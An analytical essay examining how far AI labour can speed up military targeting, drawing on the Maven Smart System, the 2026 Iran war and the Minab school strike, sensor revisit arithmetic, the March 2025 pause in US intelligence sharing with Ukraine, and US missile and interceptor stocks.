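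Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The brief is about how the army built the system and omits operational details because the system was in use. It reports the match but doesn't give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate. "Match" could therefore mean equal speed, volume or quality, and a small team might manage the first two without the third.

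The headcounts may not cover the same work either. At least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, contributed software to Maven. Their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, and other people labelled the training images. Counting all these people would shrink the hundredfold gain, though many cells can share the software once it exists.

An exercise also cannot show how a cell performs against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Practice targets do not hide among families or switch off their radios, and nobody dies when the cell picks a wrong one. Even in exercises, soldiers noticed that changes in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes turned algorithms off when accuracy fell. Turning them off is good practice, but the 20 people then have to do the work themselves.

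I expect the saving is large, because so much of the old work was copying data from one system to another.

 

Army leaders hope to reach a much higher rate of 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions and no two look at the same target, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### A thousand targets a day, or five thousand

Accounts of Maven often give figures of fewer than 100 targets a day before it, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with language models. These figures appear to come from one anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, and retellings differ on what they count. GZERO Media (2026) writes that the system could "process" 1,000 targets a day and then 5,000. *Point, click, destroy* says America is able to "identify and hit" 5,000. The website AIChief describes a rise in strikes, from fewer than 100 a day. CSIS gives no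 daily totals and reports the official's claim as a tenfold gain in targeting speed from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models.

| Figure | What it refers to | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 a day | Capacity to process targets or to strike them, depending on the retelling | An anonymous official, through Manson |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | Army leaders, as a goal |
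| 70 on some days, 267 on the busiest | Possible targets passed to Ukraine | Manson's book, as Kraus reports it |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | US Central Command |

Only the last row counts strikes. The Ukrainian row counts target nominations, because the Americans sent locations and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. The 5,000 is probably a processing capacity, since software can prepare 5,000 target files in a day but cannot supply 5,000 munitions. According to CSIS figures that Pigman (2026) gives in *AI at war*, the pace in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. If Maven could process 5,000 a day, something other than its processing capacity limited that pace.

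Assigning 100 AI workers to each of the 5,000 targets, all running at once, would take 500,000 copies. That is less than half of the million or more that even a country with a tenth of the newest Nvidia chips could run, based on Epoch AI's estimate. A sevenfold lead in chips would therefore add little to the preparation of target files. This calculation leaves out the chips needed to scan video and satellite images, which could require many more.

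### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Central Command has confirmed that it used AI tools and says they cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how Maven had performed.

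Maven clearly helped, but the first day is weak evidence of how much. Manson told Hendrix that the 1,000 strikes need not be "because of AI". An opening attack uses aircraft and missiles moved into place over weeks, and targets that analysts have studied for years. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and software would have saved the most time on these late additions. Measuring Maven's effect fairly would require comparing the same attack with and without it, which nobody can do.

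One of the sites struck that day was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media report 182 deaths.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures in 2018. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents the school's own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as a military facility. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen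 current and former officials, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

Early accounts of the Minab school strike blamed people and old data. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have led to the strike. Officials told the paper that new technology was an unlikely cause. In Bloomberg's account, published in September, AI played a larger part. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to catch stale or contradictory intelligence. Maven had helped cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time for final checks. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and no one from them reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable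 intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may well be true, and it is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because users can rely on a program for a check it does not perform even when it works as designed.

Another report is harder to reconcile with this account. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did have alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Perhaps some people ignored warnings while others assumed the software would have caught any problem. The Pentagon's own report might settle this, but in October officials were planning to withhold it until after the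 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until it is released, the account of what went wrong inside Central Command rests mostly on anonymous officials.

On the evidence so far, the failure came after collection and analysis. A satellite photographed the school and an analyst recorded the change, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. More AI labour could have helped here. A language model can easily reread every file on a list of 1,000 targets, which is tedious for people, and after the strike Palantir added a tool that does this. It has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. But the tool can only check information it has access to. To help on 27 February, it would have needed either a connection to the system that held the 2019 note or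 newer images of the site, and somebody would have needed the authority and time to act on what it found.

### Why the number of targets says little about accuracy

A count of targets struck includes those struck by mistake, such as the school. If a force strikes 100 targets a day and 1% of them are mistakes, it makes one mistake a day. If it strikes 1,000 a day, it makes ten mistakes at the same error rate, or twenty if haste doubles the rate, and the count rises tenfold in either case.

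Detection software also raises many false alarms, because most of what it scans is harmless. In an invented case, 1,000 of a million vehicles are missile launchers, and the software catches 90% of the launchers but mislabels 1% of the other vehicles. It flags 900 launchers and 9,990 other vehicles, so only about 8% of its flags are right. It still saves a lot of work, since checking the flags at a minute each takes people about 180 hours, against nearly 17,000 hours for all the vehicles. But the saving is safe only if people actually make those checks, and one officer in Manson's book describes agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

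Damage assessment shows whether a missile destroyed a building, but not whether the building belonged on the target list. Exercise planners could measure such errors directly by planting schools, decoys and outdated entries among the practice targets. They could then count how many of these a cell of 20 people approves at 100 decisions an hour and how many at 1,000.

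## Sensors: what analysis cannot recover if nothing observed it

In Minab, a satellite had photographed the school years before the strike, so better analysis of the files could have caught the mistake. But if a mobile launcher drives out, fires and hides again between two satellite passes, no file records it, and additional AI analysts would have nothing to analyze.

A simple model gives the odds. Suppose a sensor looks at a valley every T hours, and a launcher stands in the open for d hours, starting at a moment unrelated to the sensor's timetable. If d is smaller than T,

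chance of a sighting = d / T.

If a target is exposed for 20 minutes and a sensor looks once every two hours, the chance of a sighting is 20/120, or one in six, regardless of the number of analysts. A sighting is certain once the exposure lasts as long as the gap between looks.

More sensors raise the chance, and they do so best when somebody coordinates their timing.

| Sensors, each returning every two hours | Chance if evenly spaced | Chance if their timing is unrelated |
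|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 42% |
| 6 | 100% | 67% |
| 12 | 100% | 89% |

Faster analysis does matter if the force wants to act while the launcher is still there. Suppose an image takes 5 minutes to reach the ground and human analysts need 10 more to recognise the launcher. The sensor must then look during the first 5 minutes of the exposure, which happens one time in 24. If AI labour cuts the analysis to half a minute, the chance rises to about one in eight, or 12.1%. Instant analysis would raise it only to 12.5%. The first AI analysts therefore provide almost all the gain from faster analysis, and after that only a shorter gap between looks or a faster data link helps much.

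### What lengthens the gap

The most basic limit is how much area sensors can cover. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and watches a strip 2 kilometres wide searches 200 square kilometres an hour. Searching 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Lebanon, takes 50 hours of flying. With 25 drones in the air, a force could look at every spot once every two hours. It would need 150 drones in the air to be sure of seeing a launcher that stays out for 20 minutes.

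If the enemy shoots down a tenth of the surviving drones each day and no replacements arrive, about 72 of the 150 remain after a week. By then the gap has grown from 20 minutes to 42, and the chance of a sighting has fallen from certainty to just under half.

Following a target takes more sensor time than finding it. Two hours after it was last seen, a truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 80 kilometres of that spot, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres, compared with about 140 after ten minutes. Roads narrow the search, and software can work out which ones the truck could have taken, but the area still grows with the square of the time since the last sighting.

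Cloud blocks ordinary cameras but not radar satellites, though a radar image may not show whether a long vehicle is a launcher or a fuel tanker. A satellite also cannot photograph everything within its view. If cloud covers the valley half the time, and the satellite can photograph only a quarter of the valleys on each pass, the one-in-six chance falls to one in 48.

An enemy can interfere with sensors directly. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, Russia began equipping five of its strategic missile divisions in 2018 with Peresvet, a laser that can blind satellites to hide missile movements. China has ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors, and its exercises regularly include jammers against space-based radars and communications. In May 2026 Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar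 satellite that Ukraine uses for imagery. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* says that control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio waves and other signals that sensors and links depend on, is a condition of victory in a war fought with AI.

Data links can also be the bottleneck. If each of the 150 drones sends video at 5 megabits a second, they need 750 megabits a second. If jamming cuts the link to a tenth of that, only 15 can send their video. AI software on the drone can help by recognising a truck and sending a small cropped picture with a position. That software runs on a chip inside the drone, so a national lead in data centres does little for it during the flight, although data centres help to train it.

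### Getting more from the same sensors

AI labour could decide where to point sensors much better than a rushed staff. Suppose a launcher can appear in any of twelve valleys, a satellite can photograph three on each pass, and the timing of a pass is right one time in six. If the staff choose valleys at random, they include the right one a quarter of the time, so they see the launcher on one pass in 24. If AI analysts find from years of records that three of the valleys account for 60% of past appearances, photographing those three lets the force see the launcher on one pass in ten, which is 2.4 times as often with the same satellite.

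The launcher crews can respond by choosing their valleys at random, which lowers the chance back to one in 24 but sometimes puts them in valleys with worse roads or less cover. Even if they never respond, perfect sensor pointing could not raise the chance above one in six.

Old images offer a larger gain. The launcher is in the open for 20 minutes, but its tunnel took months to dig, and the access road stays visible for years. For the tunnel, d is far longer than T, so even a satellite that passes once a day will have photographed the digging many times. Those images may sit unread in an archive because satellites take far more than people can review, in which case an apparent shortage of sensors is really a shortage of analysis. AI labour could search the archive and find the tunnels, so that the military could watch a few dozen entrances instead of searching 10,000 square kilometres.

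Combining sources can help in the same way. Frank Bradley, who commands American special operations forces, said AI models, along with well-timed intelligence and cyber support, made possible the April rescue of a downed F-15 pilot, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Американские военные больше не знают, чему верить*. His praise does not show what the models added, but they could plausibly help search many kinds of data for one person.

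Combined data can also lead to confident but wrong conclusions. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* recounts that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. More copies of the same model, given the same data, might well have reached the same conclusion.

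Information theory sets the outer limit. Let X be the launcher's true position, Y everything the sensors recorded and Z the analysts' report. If the analysts learn about X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This result, the data-processing inequality, means that a report cannot contain more information about the launcher than the recordings did. If the forest canopy looks the same with and without a truck under it, no amount of study will tell the two images apart. Y includes the whole archive, however, and most staffs probably extract only a small part of what it holds. The inequality leaves plenty of room for improvement before it starts to bind.

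A clever planner can sometimes make the enemy reveal new information. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an essay in War on the Rocks, a soldier describes doing this near the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk on 5 January 2025. His unit did not know who held a trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended over the radio to be in it and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone overhead filmed two Russian soldiers and an unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check. The trick took only a radio call and exposed men the drone had not seen. Thousands of AI planners might think of many such tricks, but this one worked only because a thermal camera was already above the trench.

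### When the hider has AI too

A RAND report by Zachary Burdette and six co-authors, which the MIT Security Studies Program dates to 22 January 2026, takes the question furthest. They examine what would still constrain armies that were no longer limited by human brainpower, looking at four competitions: hiding versus finding, quantity versus quality, central versus local command, and cyber offence versus defence. They expect quantity to gain against quality, favour a mixture of central and local command, and expect cyber defence to benefit in the long run.

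According to the report's key findings, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI & Warfare*, AI will help finders by quickly combining data from many sensors, but hiders can use it to run elaborate deceptions. Finders will therefore not necessarily win if armies invest in deception, as the report recommends the United States do.

The report's main idea, according to ScienceBlog, is a "fog of war machine", software that manages deception much as a battle management system manages an attack. It would direct physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead, and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

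The revisit model's one-in-six chance of detection assumed that the launcher appears at a random moment. A crew that knows the satellite's timetable can reduce that chance to zero by coming out just after a pass and returning to the tunnel 20 minutes later, long before the next one. This takes little planning when there are few satellites and their orbits are predictable. Finding a safe moment is much harder with hundreds of satellites, drones and listening posts to avoid, and AI labour would help the hider do it. But no safe moment exists once some sensor passes at least every 20 minutes.

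Decoys can defeat analysis even when sensors detect every object. Suppose 10 launchers stand among 90 decoys that look identical to every available sensor. The best possible analyst, human or machine, can say only that each object has a 10% chance of being a launcher. A force that fires at them one by one will use ten missiles, on average, for each launcher it hits. Now suppose the force gets a heat sensor that exposes 80% of the decoys. Only 18 decoys remain, so each remaining object has a 36% chance of being a launcher. The new sensor has more than tripled the chance that each missile hits a launcher, which extra analysis of the old images could not do.

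Before the RAND report, War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) argued that AI might help those who hide more than those who search, and used the phrase "fog of war machines". It pointed out that deception in past wars was mostly improvised, even when it succeeded, as when the British convinced Germany that the Allies would land at Calais and not in Normandy. An AI planner could make deception routine. That forecast is reasonable, but there is little evidence from combat. The Pokrovsk soldier, who later founded a company that develops decoys, writes that he saw a fake call fool people but has not observed the effect on automated classifiers.

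An earlier RAND report found that attacks designed to hide objects from AI detectors pose less risk to the American military than academic research suggests. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of the detector and are hard to carry out in the field, and combining different kinds of sensor weakens them further. The report also found that cheaper and simpler ways to fool a detector often work better. Its findings therefore cast more doubt on the effectiveness of exotic camouflage patterns than on that of ordinary decoys.

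A staff can also misread an enemy whose forces are all visible. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making*, posted in 2016, describes an older war game in which no forces were hidden. One side made nine feints, meaning movements designed to mislead. Software identified four of them and the human staff identified three. That difference is too small to be meaningful, and current models might do much better, but both the software and the staff missed more than half of the feints. Better analysis could have helped here, because every unit was already in view.

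### Does it matter that combining data is hard?

According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report also argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, so no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time.

The difficulty lies in matching detections from different sensors. Suppose three sensors each detect 20 vehicles in the same area, and the staff must work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to group them. A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard, since with two sensors a standard method quickly finds the best matching even for thousands of vehicles. With three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case exactly without the time growing explosively as the cases get larger.

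The NP-hardness of matching is a weak obstacle because it concerns exact answers to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van is also NP-hard, but delivery firms routinely use methods that find good routes. A targeting cell can likewise accept a match that is very probably right.

The hider faces the same kind of difficulty. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies how to alter a robot's sensor readings, on a limited budget, so that the robot heads for a decoy goal. The paper proves that choosing the best alterations is NP-hard, then gives a method that can still handle larger cases. If worst-case hardness stopped finders, it should stop deceivers too.

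The worst case is more relevant in war than in business, because an enemy can deliberately create difficult cases, whereas customers do not choose their addresses to confuse a delivery firm. An enemy can, for example, make vehicles cross paths where the sensors see them poorly. But in such cases, the data usually become inadequate before the computing power does. If two identical trucks enter a tunnel and come out ten minutes later, even a perfect solver cannot tell which is which. More computing helps when the data are sufficient and the matching is merely laborious. The stronger part of RAND's argument is therefore that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

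### When Ukraine lost American intelligence

In March 2025 the United States suddenly stopped sharing much of its intelligence with Ukraine, which gives a rough test of what happens when an army loses sensors during a war. The pause followed a quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky at the White House on 28 February. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the pause from 3 to 11 March, while the Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* puts it at nearly a week, perhaps because some links stayed open until 5 March.

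Accounts of what the Americans cut also differ. One source told Defense One (2025) that the pause covered only intelligence collected over Russian territory. The same article quotes a reporter for The Economist, who wrote that the pause also covered alerts and targeting data for HIMARS, the American rocket launchers that Ukraine uses. According to RBC-Ukraine, Sky News first reported a halt limited to strikes inside Russia and later reported a full suspension. Daily Herald's *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia* cites a person familiar with the decision, who described one exception for information needed to protect Ukrainian troops under attack.

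The clearest effect was on long-range strikes. An officer in Kursk, the Russian region where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024, told the paper that the last American coordinates for a long-range drone strike arrived on 3 March. At least one group of HIMARS launchers had already gone roughly a month without coordinates for targets more than about 40 miles beyond the front. The effect on ATACMS, the longer-range missiles that HIMARS can fire, was probably small because Ukraine had few of them left.

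Warnings suffered as well. Just Security explains that American intelligence had given Ukraine time to activate air defences, move valuable equipment and sound sirens. Meduza (2025), citing The New York Times, reported that the pause affected information used to warn of drone and missile attacks. In a press report reposted by the blog Maya's Corner (2026), a Ukrainian government source said that Ukraine could no longer detect Russian bombers as they took off inside Russia. More analysts in Kyiv could not have replaced the lost intelligence, much of which came from satellites, Global Hawk drones, and Poseidon and Rivet Joint reconnaissance aircraft. The Russia specialist Mark Galeotti describes the most useful of it as "use it or lose it", and a report of a take-off is useful for a warning only if it arrives within minutes.

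Other losses were easier to replace. Meduza also cited Valeriy Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, who said the halt mostly concerned imagery and was not critical because European companies have their own satellites, though not all of them focus on military movements. France continued to share its intelligence.

### What happened in Kursk

Ukraine lost a great deal of ground in Kursk during the same days. It held about 514 square miles there at its peak on 24 August 2024, and Russia had retaken slightly more than 70% of that by 12 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk*. Russia retook about 110 square miles between the White House quarrel and the 11 March talks in Jeddah that ended the pause. That was about ten square miles a day, up from an average of a little over one in the previous six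 months.

The timing suggests a link. Meduza reported that soldiers at the front told The New York Times the lack of American intelligence in Kursk was "especially problematic". George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the fighting daily, was "pretty confident" that the cutoff hastened Ukraine's decision to withdraw, but he also warned that correlation is not causation. Ukraine had been losing ground in Kursk for months, and Russia had brought in North Korean troops and was launching a new counteroffensive, so Ukraine might have had to leave anyway.

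The United States froze weapons deliveries at the same time, which further complicates the comparison. The freeze probably mattered less over so short a period, because an army can fight for a week with stockpiled weapons but cannot stockpile satellite images of events that have not happened yet. Rob Lee, a former Marine officer who studies the war, told the Daily Herald that Ukraine's stockpiles had improved after a rush of deliveries in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

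Elsewhere on the front, Ukraine's military reported little effect in the first days of the pause. One likely reason is that its own small drones already watched the ground near the front line. Ukraine had few substitutes for American sensors when observing areas deep inside Russia, so the pause probably did the most harm there.

The pause has another flaw as an experiment on sensors, because it took away American analysts along with American satellites. The United States had been sending Ukraine raw observations and finished analysis, such as "strike packages" for long-range attacks and advice on Russian decoys and jamming. Where European images were available, more AI labour in Kyiv might have replaced some of that analysis. The missed bomber take-offs are better evidence for the importance of sensors than the retreat from Kursk, even though the retreat received more attention.

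### How quickly the supply of sensors grows

China is a good example of how fast a rich and determined state can add sensors. An American Space Force general quoted by TWZ says that China had fewer than 100 satellites of all kinds in 2013 and now has more than 500 for remote sensing alone, the second-best such network in the world. Its remote-sensing fleet therefore grew at least fivefold in about thirteen years, or about 13% a year, and the true rate was higher because the 2013 total included other kinds of satellites.

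Recent growth looks slower. The Space Force publishes its estimates in successive fact sheets, and DevX and DIGITIMES reported earlier editions.

| Edition | Chinese satellites in orbit | Able to collect intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (DevX) | Over 1,060 | 510+ |
| July 2025 (DIGITIMES) | Over 1,189 | Over 500 |
| July 2026 (U.S. Space Force) | 1,506 | 510+ |

The total rose by about 40% while the published number of intelligence satellites did not change. That number is given with a plus sign, so it may leave out some growth, or the Space Force may not have updated it. Additions in the preceding period better indicate the pace. China added 20 such satellites between April and July 2024, according to Erickson's *Latest “Space Threat Fact Sheet” & Annex from Headquarters Space Force Intelligence*, and another 20 by February 2025, according to DevX. Adding 40 satellites in ten months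 to a base of about 470 amounts to growth of roughly 10% a year. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

In the revisit model, 10% more satellites with evenly spaced passes would raise the chance of seeing the launcher from 16.7% to 18.3%. That is slow progress, but it partly reflects how China chose to use its money and rockets. It had launched 368 satellites for two communications networks by June 2026, and could presumably have built and launched more imaging satellites with some of the same resources. Counting satellites also leaves out improvements in what each one can see.

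Near the front, the supply of sensors can grow much faster, because a cheap drone with a camera is a sensor. *Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable*, a RAND study of the lessons of Ukraine by Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues, finds that large numbers of small drones can locate, identify and track enemy forces even when neither side controls the air. It also finds that commercial satellite networks held up well during the war, and recommends that the United States spread its own sensors over many satellites. An enemy would then have to destroy or blind many of them to open a long gap in coverage.

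Large networks of this kind create more work for AI. If each of China's 510 satellites could view a given patch of sea just once a day, one would pass over it every three minutes on average, too often for an aircraft carrier to hide between passes. But some of the satellites carry radio receivers instead of cameras, clouds block the view of others, and each has many other places to cover. Somebody has to choose where each satellite looks, match a radio signal from one to a radar image from another, and do it again before the ship has moved far. A small staff can do this for three satellites, but a navy with hundreds may again be short of analysts.

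## Missiles, interceptors and launchers: stocks used and time to replace them

Finding a launcher achieves little if the force has no missile left to fire at it. The 2026 war with Iran is the best case for measuring this limit, because American forces fought for 39 days using Maven, and analysts have since estimated much of what they fired.

American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by the ceasefire on 8 April, according to a White House count cited by Klare. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Manson's anonymous official credited Maven with processing 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, it could have processed all 13,000 in under three days. At the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, it would have taken 13 hours.

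US Central Command announced running totals during the war. The Jerusalem Post reported the totals for the first three days, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reported the total for day 10.

| Days of the war | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2–3 | 800 | 400 |
| 4–10 | About 3,300 | About 470 |
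| 11–39 | About 8,000 | About 280 |

*Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, a CSIS analysis by Park and the retired Marine colonel Mark Cancian, gives a higher figure of over 1,000 for the first day, which is still only about a fifth of the number that Maven could supposedly process. It is also the source of the often-repeated pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after day 10. Army Recognition dates the analysis to 25 March, so it covers only part of the last period. The average of about 280 suggests that the pace later fell below 300, although Central Command's totals are too round to confirm this.

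### Why the pace fell after the first day

A shortage of missiles explains part of the fall. On the first day, Iran's air defences were still working, so American forces relied heavily on stand-off weapons, which are missiles fired from beyond the reach of most enemy defences. The main ones were the Tomahawk, which ships and submarines fire from around 1,000 miles away, and the JASSM, a stealthy cruise missile carried by aircraft. Park thinks Central Command then fired fewer of both to conserve them.

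That fits the dip on days 2 and 3, but not the later weeks. American forces began switching to cheaper weapons on day 5, and by day 14 long-range weapons made up less than 1% of what they used, according to takoekino.pro's *CSIS — США израсходовали до двух третей запасов некоторых ракет*, a Russian summary of CSIS's findings. The United States had plenty of the bombs that replaced the long-range weapons.

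After the switch, more of the strikes depended on aircraft. A ship can fire a Tomahawk without sending anyone near the target, but a crew has to fly a bomb most of the way there. Park lists aircraft maintenance and crew rest among the reasons for the slower pace. In a hypothetical force of 200 strike aircraft, if 60% are fit to fly on a given day and each flies one sortie (a single flight by one aircraft) that hits three targets, the force can strike 360 targets a day, however many target files are waiting. AI labour could help by planning repairs better. If 70% of the aircraft were fit to fly, the force could strike 420 targets a day.

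Park also suspects that the original target list ran out, after which staff had to identify each new target, check the identification and plan an attack. This casts some doubt on the claims about Maven, which is supposed to speed up that work. Perhaps the staff could process files quickly but had to wait for sensors to find new targets, or perhaps 5,000 a day was never realistic outside a demonstration.

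Israel's 2024 campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon supports the idea that strikes fall off after a very busy first day because the attacker has worked through its prepared list of targets. According to Airwars, the Israeli military announced 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours and 280 per day later that week. The Israeli air force had little need for missiles with a 1,000-mile range, since Lebanon borders Israel, yet its pace fell even more sharply.

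Iran still had many targets worth striking, but American forces ran short of ones they could find and reach. American intelligence agencies believe Iran retains 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, according to a November Wall Street Journal report relayed by Homeland Security Newswire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran’s Missiles. China’s Will Be a Far Greater Challenge*. Iran now builds about 50 a month, according to a Western intelligence estimate that Bloomberg published and the Russian site 72news.ru summarised. At that rate it could have added some 350 between the ceasefire and mid-November, so more than 1,000 probably survived the bombing. Israel and the United States had together struck over 15,000 targets in Iran by day 14, and Park attributes more than half of them to Israel, or over 530 a day.

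The April ceasefire is the clearest case of political choice. CSIS has said throughout that the United States had enough munitions to keep fighting Iran, so no shortage forced it to stop. Fighting resumed in the summer, after Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that a June ceasefire had collapsed, and had died down again by October. During the 39 days of fighting, politics is harder to separate from scarcity. Saving Tomahawks for a possible war with China is a choice, but a larger stock would have made it unnecessary. There is no public evidence that Washington capped daily strikes.

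Most likely, missile rationing slowed the first week, and the supply of aircraft and new targets set the pace after that. Nobody outside Central Command can say how much each mattered. More AI analysts could have helped much only if aircraft were waiting for approved targets, so it would be useful to know whether that happened or whether there were more approved targets than aircraft could strike.

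### How many missiles the war used

The Pentagon keeps the size of its missile stocks secret. In CSIS's April analysis, *Last Rounds?*, Cancian and Park estimate them by adding up the deliveries listed in two decades of budget documents, taking off 5% for training and testing, and subtracting what American forces fired in earlier wars or gave away. Their figures for the Iran war combine official statements, press reports and data from the Gulf states.

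The estimates changed as the war went on. In the table, Patriot and THAAD are interceptors, missiles that destroy incoming missiles or aircraft. THAAD works at higher altitude and longer range than Patriot. The April Patriot figures come from CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*, those for July from Stars and Stripes, and those for November from J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

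| Weapon | Date of CSIS estimate | Stock before the war | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | April and May | About 3,000 (implied) | Over 1,000 | About 2,000 (implied) |
| JASSM | April and May | About 3,300 (implied) | About 1,100 | About 2,200 (implied) |
| Patriot | April | About 2,300 | 1,050–1,430 | 870–1,250 |
| Patriot | July | About 2,300 | About 1,500 | 759–827 |
| Patriot | November | | About two-thirds | |
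| THAAD | July | 452 | 174–218 | 234–278 |
| THAAD | November | | About half | |

The implied figures are rough. They come from combining the number of missiles used with CSIS's later estimate that American forces had fired about a third of each stock.

The Patriot figure rose between April and July because fighting had resumed. Park wrote in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Iran was firing more slowly than before the ceasefire. The July estimate for THAAD was a fall of 38% to 48%. Army Times reported the lower figure and Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reported the upper one.

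Sources do disagree about how many interceptors are left. CNN's sources said the military had used nearly 80% of its THAAD interceptors, according to Gulf News, which would leave about 90, far fewer than CSIS estimates. The New York Times reported that more than 1,500 Patriots had been used and fewer than 1,700 were left, according to the Egyptian site El Balad in early December. The number used matches CSIS's estimate, but the number left is about twice as high, partly because CSIS leaves out as many as 400 older Patriots and new ones have arrived since. The Congressional Budget Office also concluded that the war had used up two-thirds of American interceptors, as reported by Oliverio (2026), in *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*.

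US officials have given conflicting accounts of munitions stocks. In May the Pentagon's spokesman told AP (2026) that the military "has everything it needs". In September, according to CBS News' *Iran war has cost $47 billion, U.S. military says*, President Trump described the supply of medium- and high-grade ammunition as "virtually unlimited", while the Pentagon's inspector general warned of "strategic inventory shortfalls". Replacing munitions accounts for about $29 billion of the $47 billion.

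The war worsened an existing shortage. Two months before it began, General Randy George, then the army's chief of staff, warned that stocks of THAAD and Patriot interceptors would stay dangerously low until 2030. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* attributes the problem partly to how the Pentagon spends money. Ships and aircraft serve in full view for 30 years, while missiles are stored in bunkers and may never be used, so the services have often cut missile purchases to pay for other things.

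### Ordinary bombs remained plentiful

American forces never came close to running out of every type of weapon. They still have hundreds of thousands of guided bombs, according to the Bloomberg report. The Russian agency Interfax reported that CSIS's November analysis sorted most conventional munitions into nine categories and found supply problems in seven, but no serious limits on bombs, air-to-air missiles and other short-range weapons in most scenarios. The war was fought from the air, so artillery shells hardly mattered.

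Bombs are also far cheaper. CSIS puts a JASSM at $2.6 million and a 1,000-pound bomb with a satellite guidance kit at under $100,000, and the two hit with the same force and similar accuracy.

The missile costs more because it flies farther. The cheaper weapons have ranges under 300 miles, often far under, so aircraft have to fly closer to the enemy to use them. This was acceptable over Iran once American and Israeli forces had destroyed much of its air defence. Some targets were still too distant or too well defended, and American forces apparently kept using a few long-range missiles against them until the ceasefire. The shortage is therefore of long-range missiles and missile-defence interceptors, and it would be much worse against an enemy whose air defences survived.

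### Why replacement takes years

Lead time is the delay between funding a weapon and receiving it. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, Park's May analysis, divides it into three parts, using the JASSMs in the fiscal year 2027 budget as an example. If Congress had provided the money on 1 October 2026, when that fiscal year began, the schedule would look like this.

| Step | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
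| The Pentagon negotiates and signs a contract | 6 months | April 2027 |
| The company delivers the first missile | 36 months | April 2030 |
| The company delivers the rest of the lot | 11 months | March 2031 |

The whole process takes 53 months. AI labour could plausibly shorten the contract negotiation, which is office work, but even if the Pentagon signed on the first day, the last missile would arrive after 47 months.

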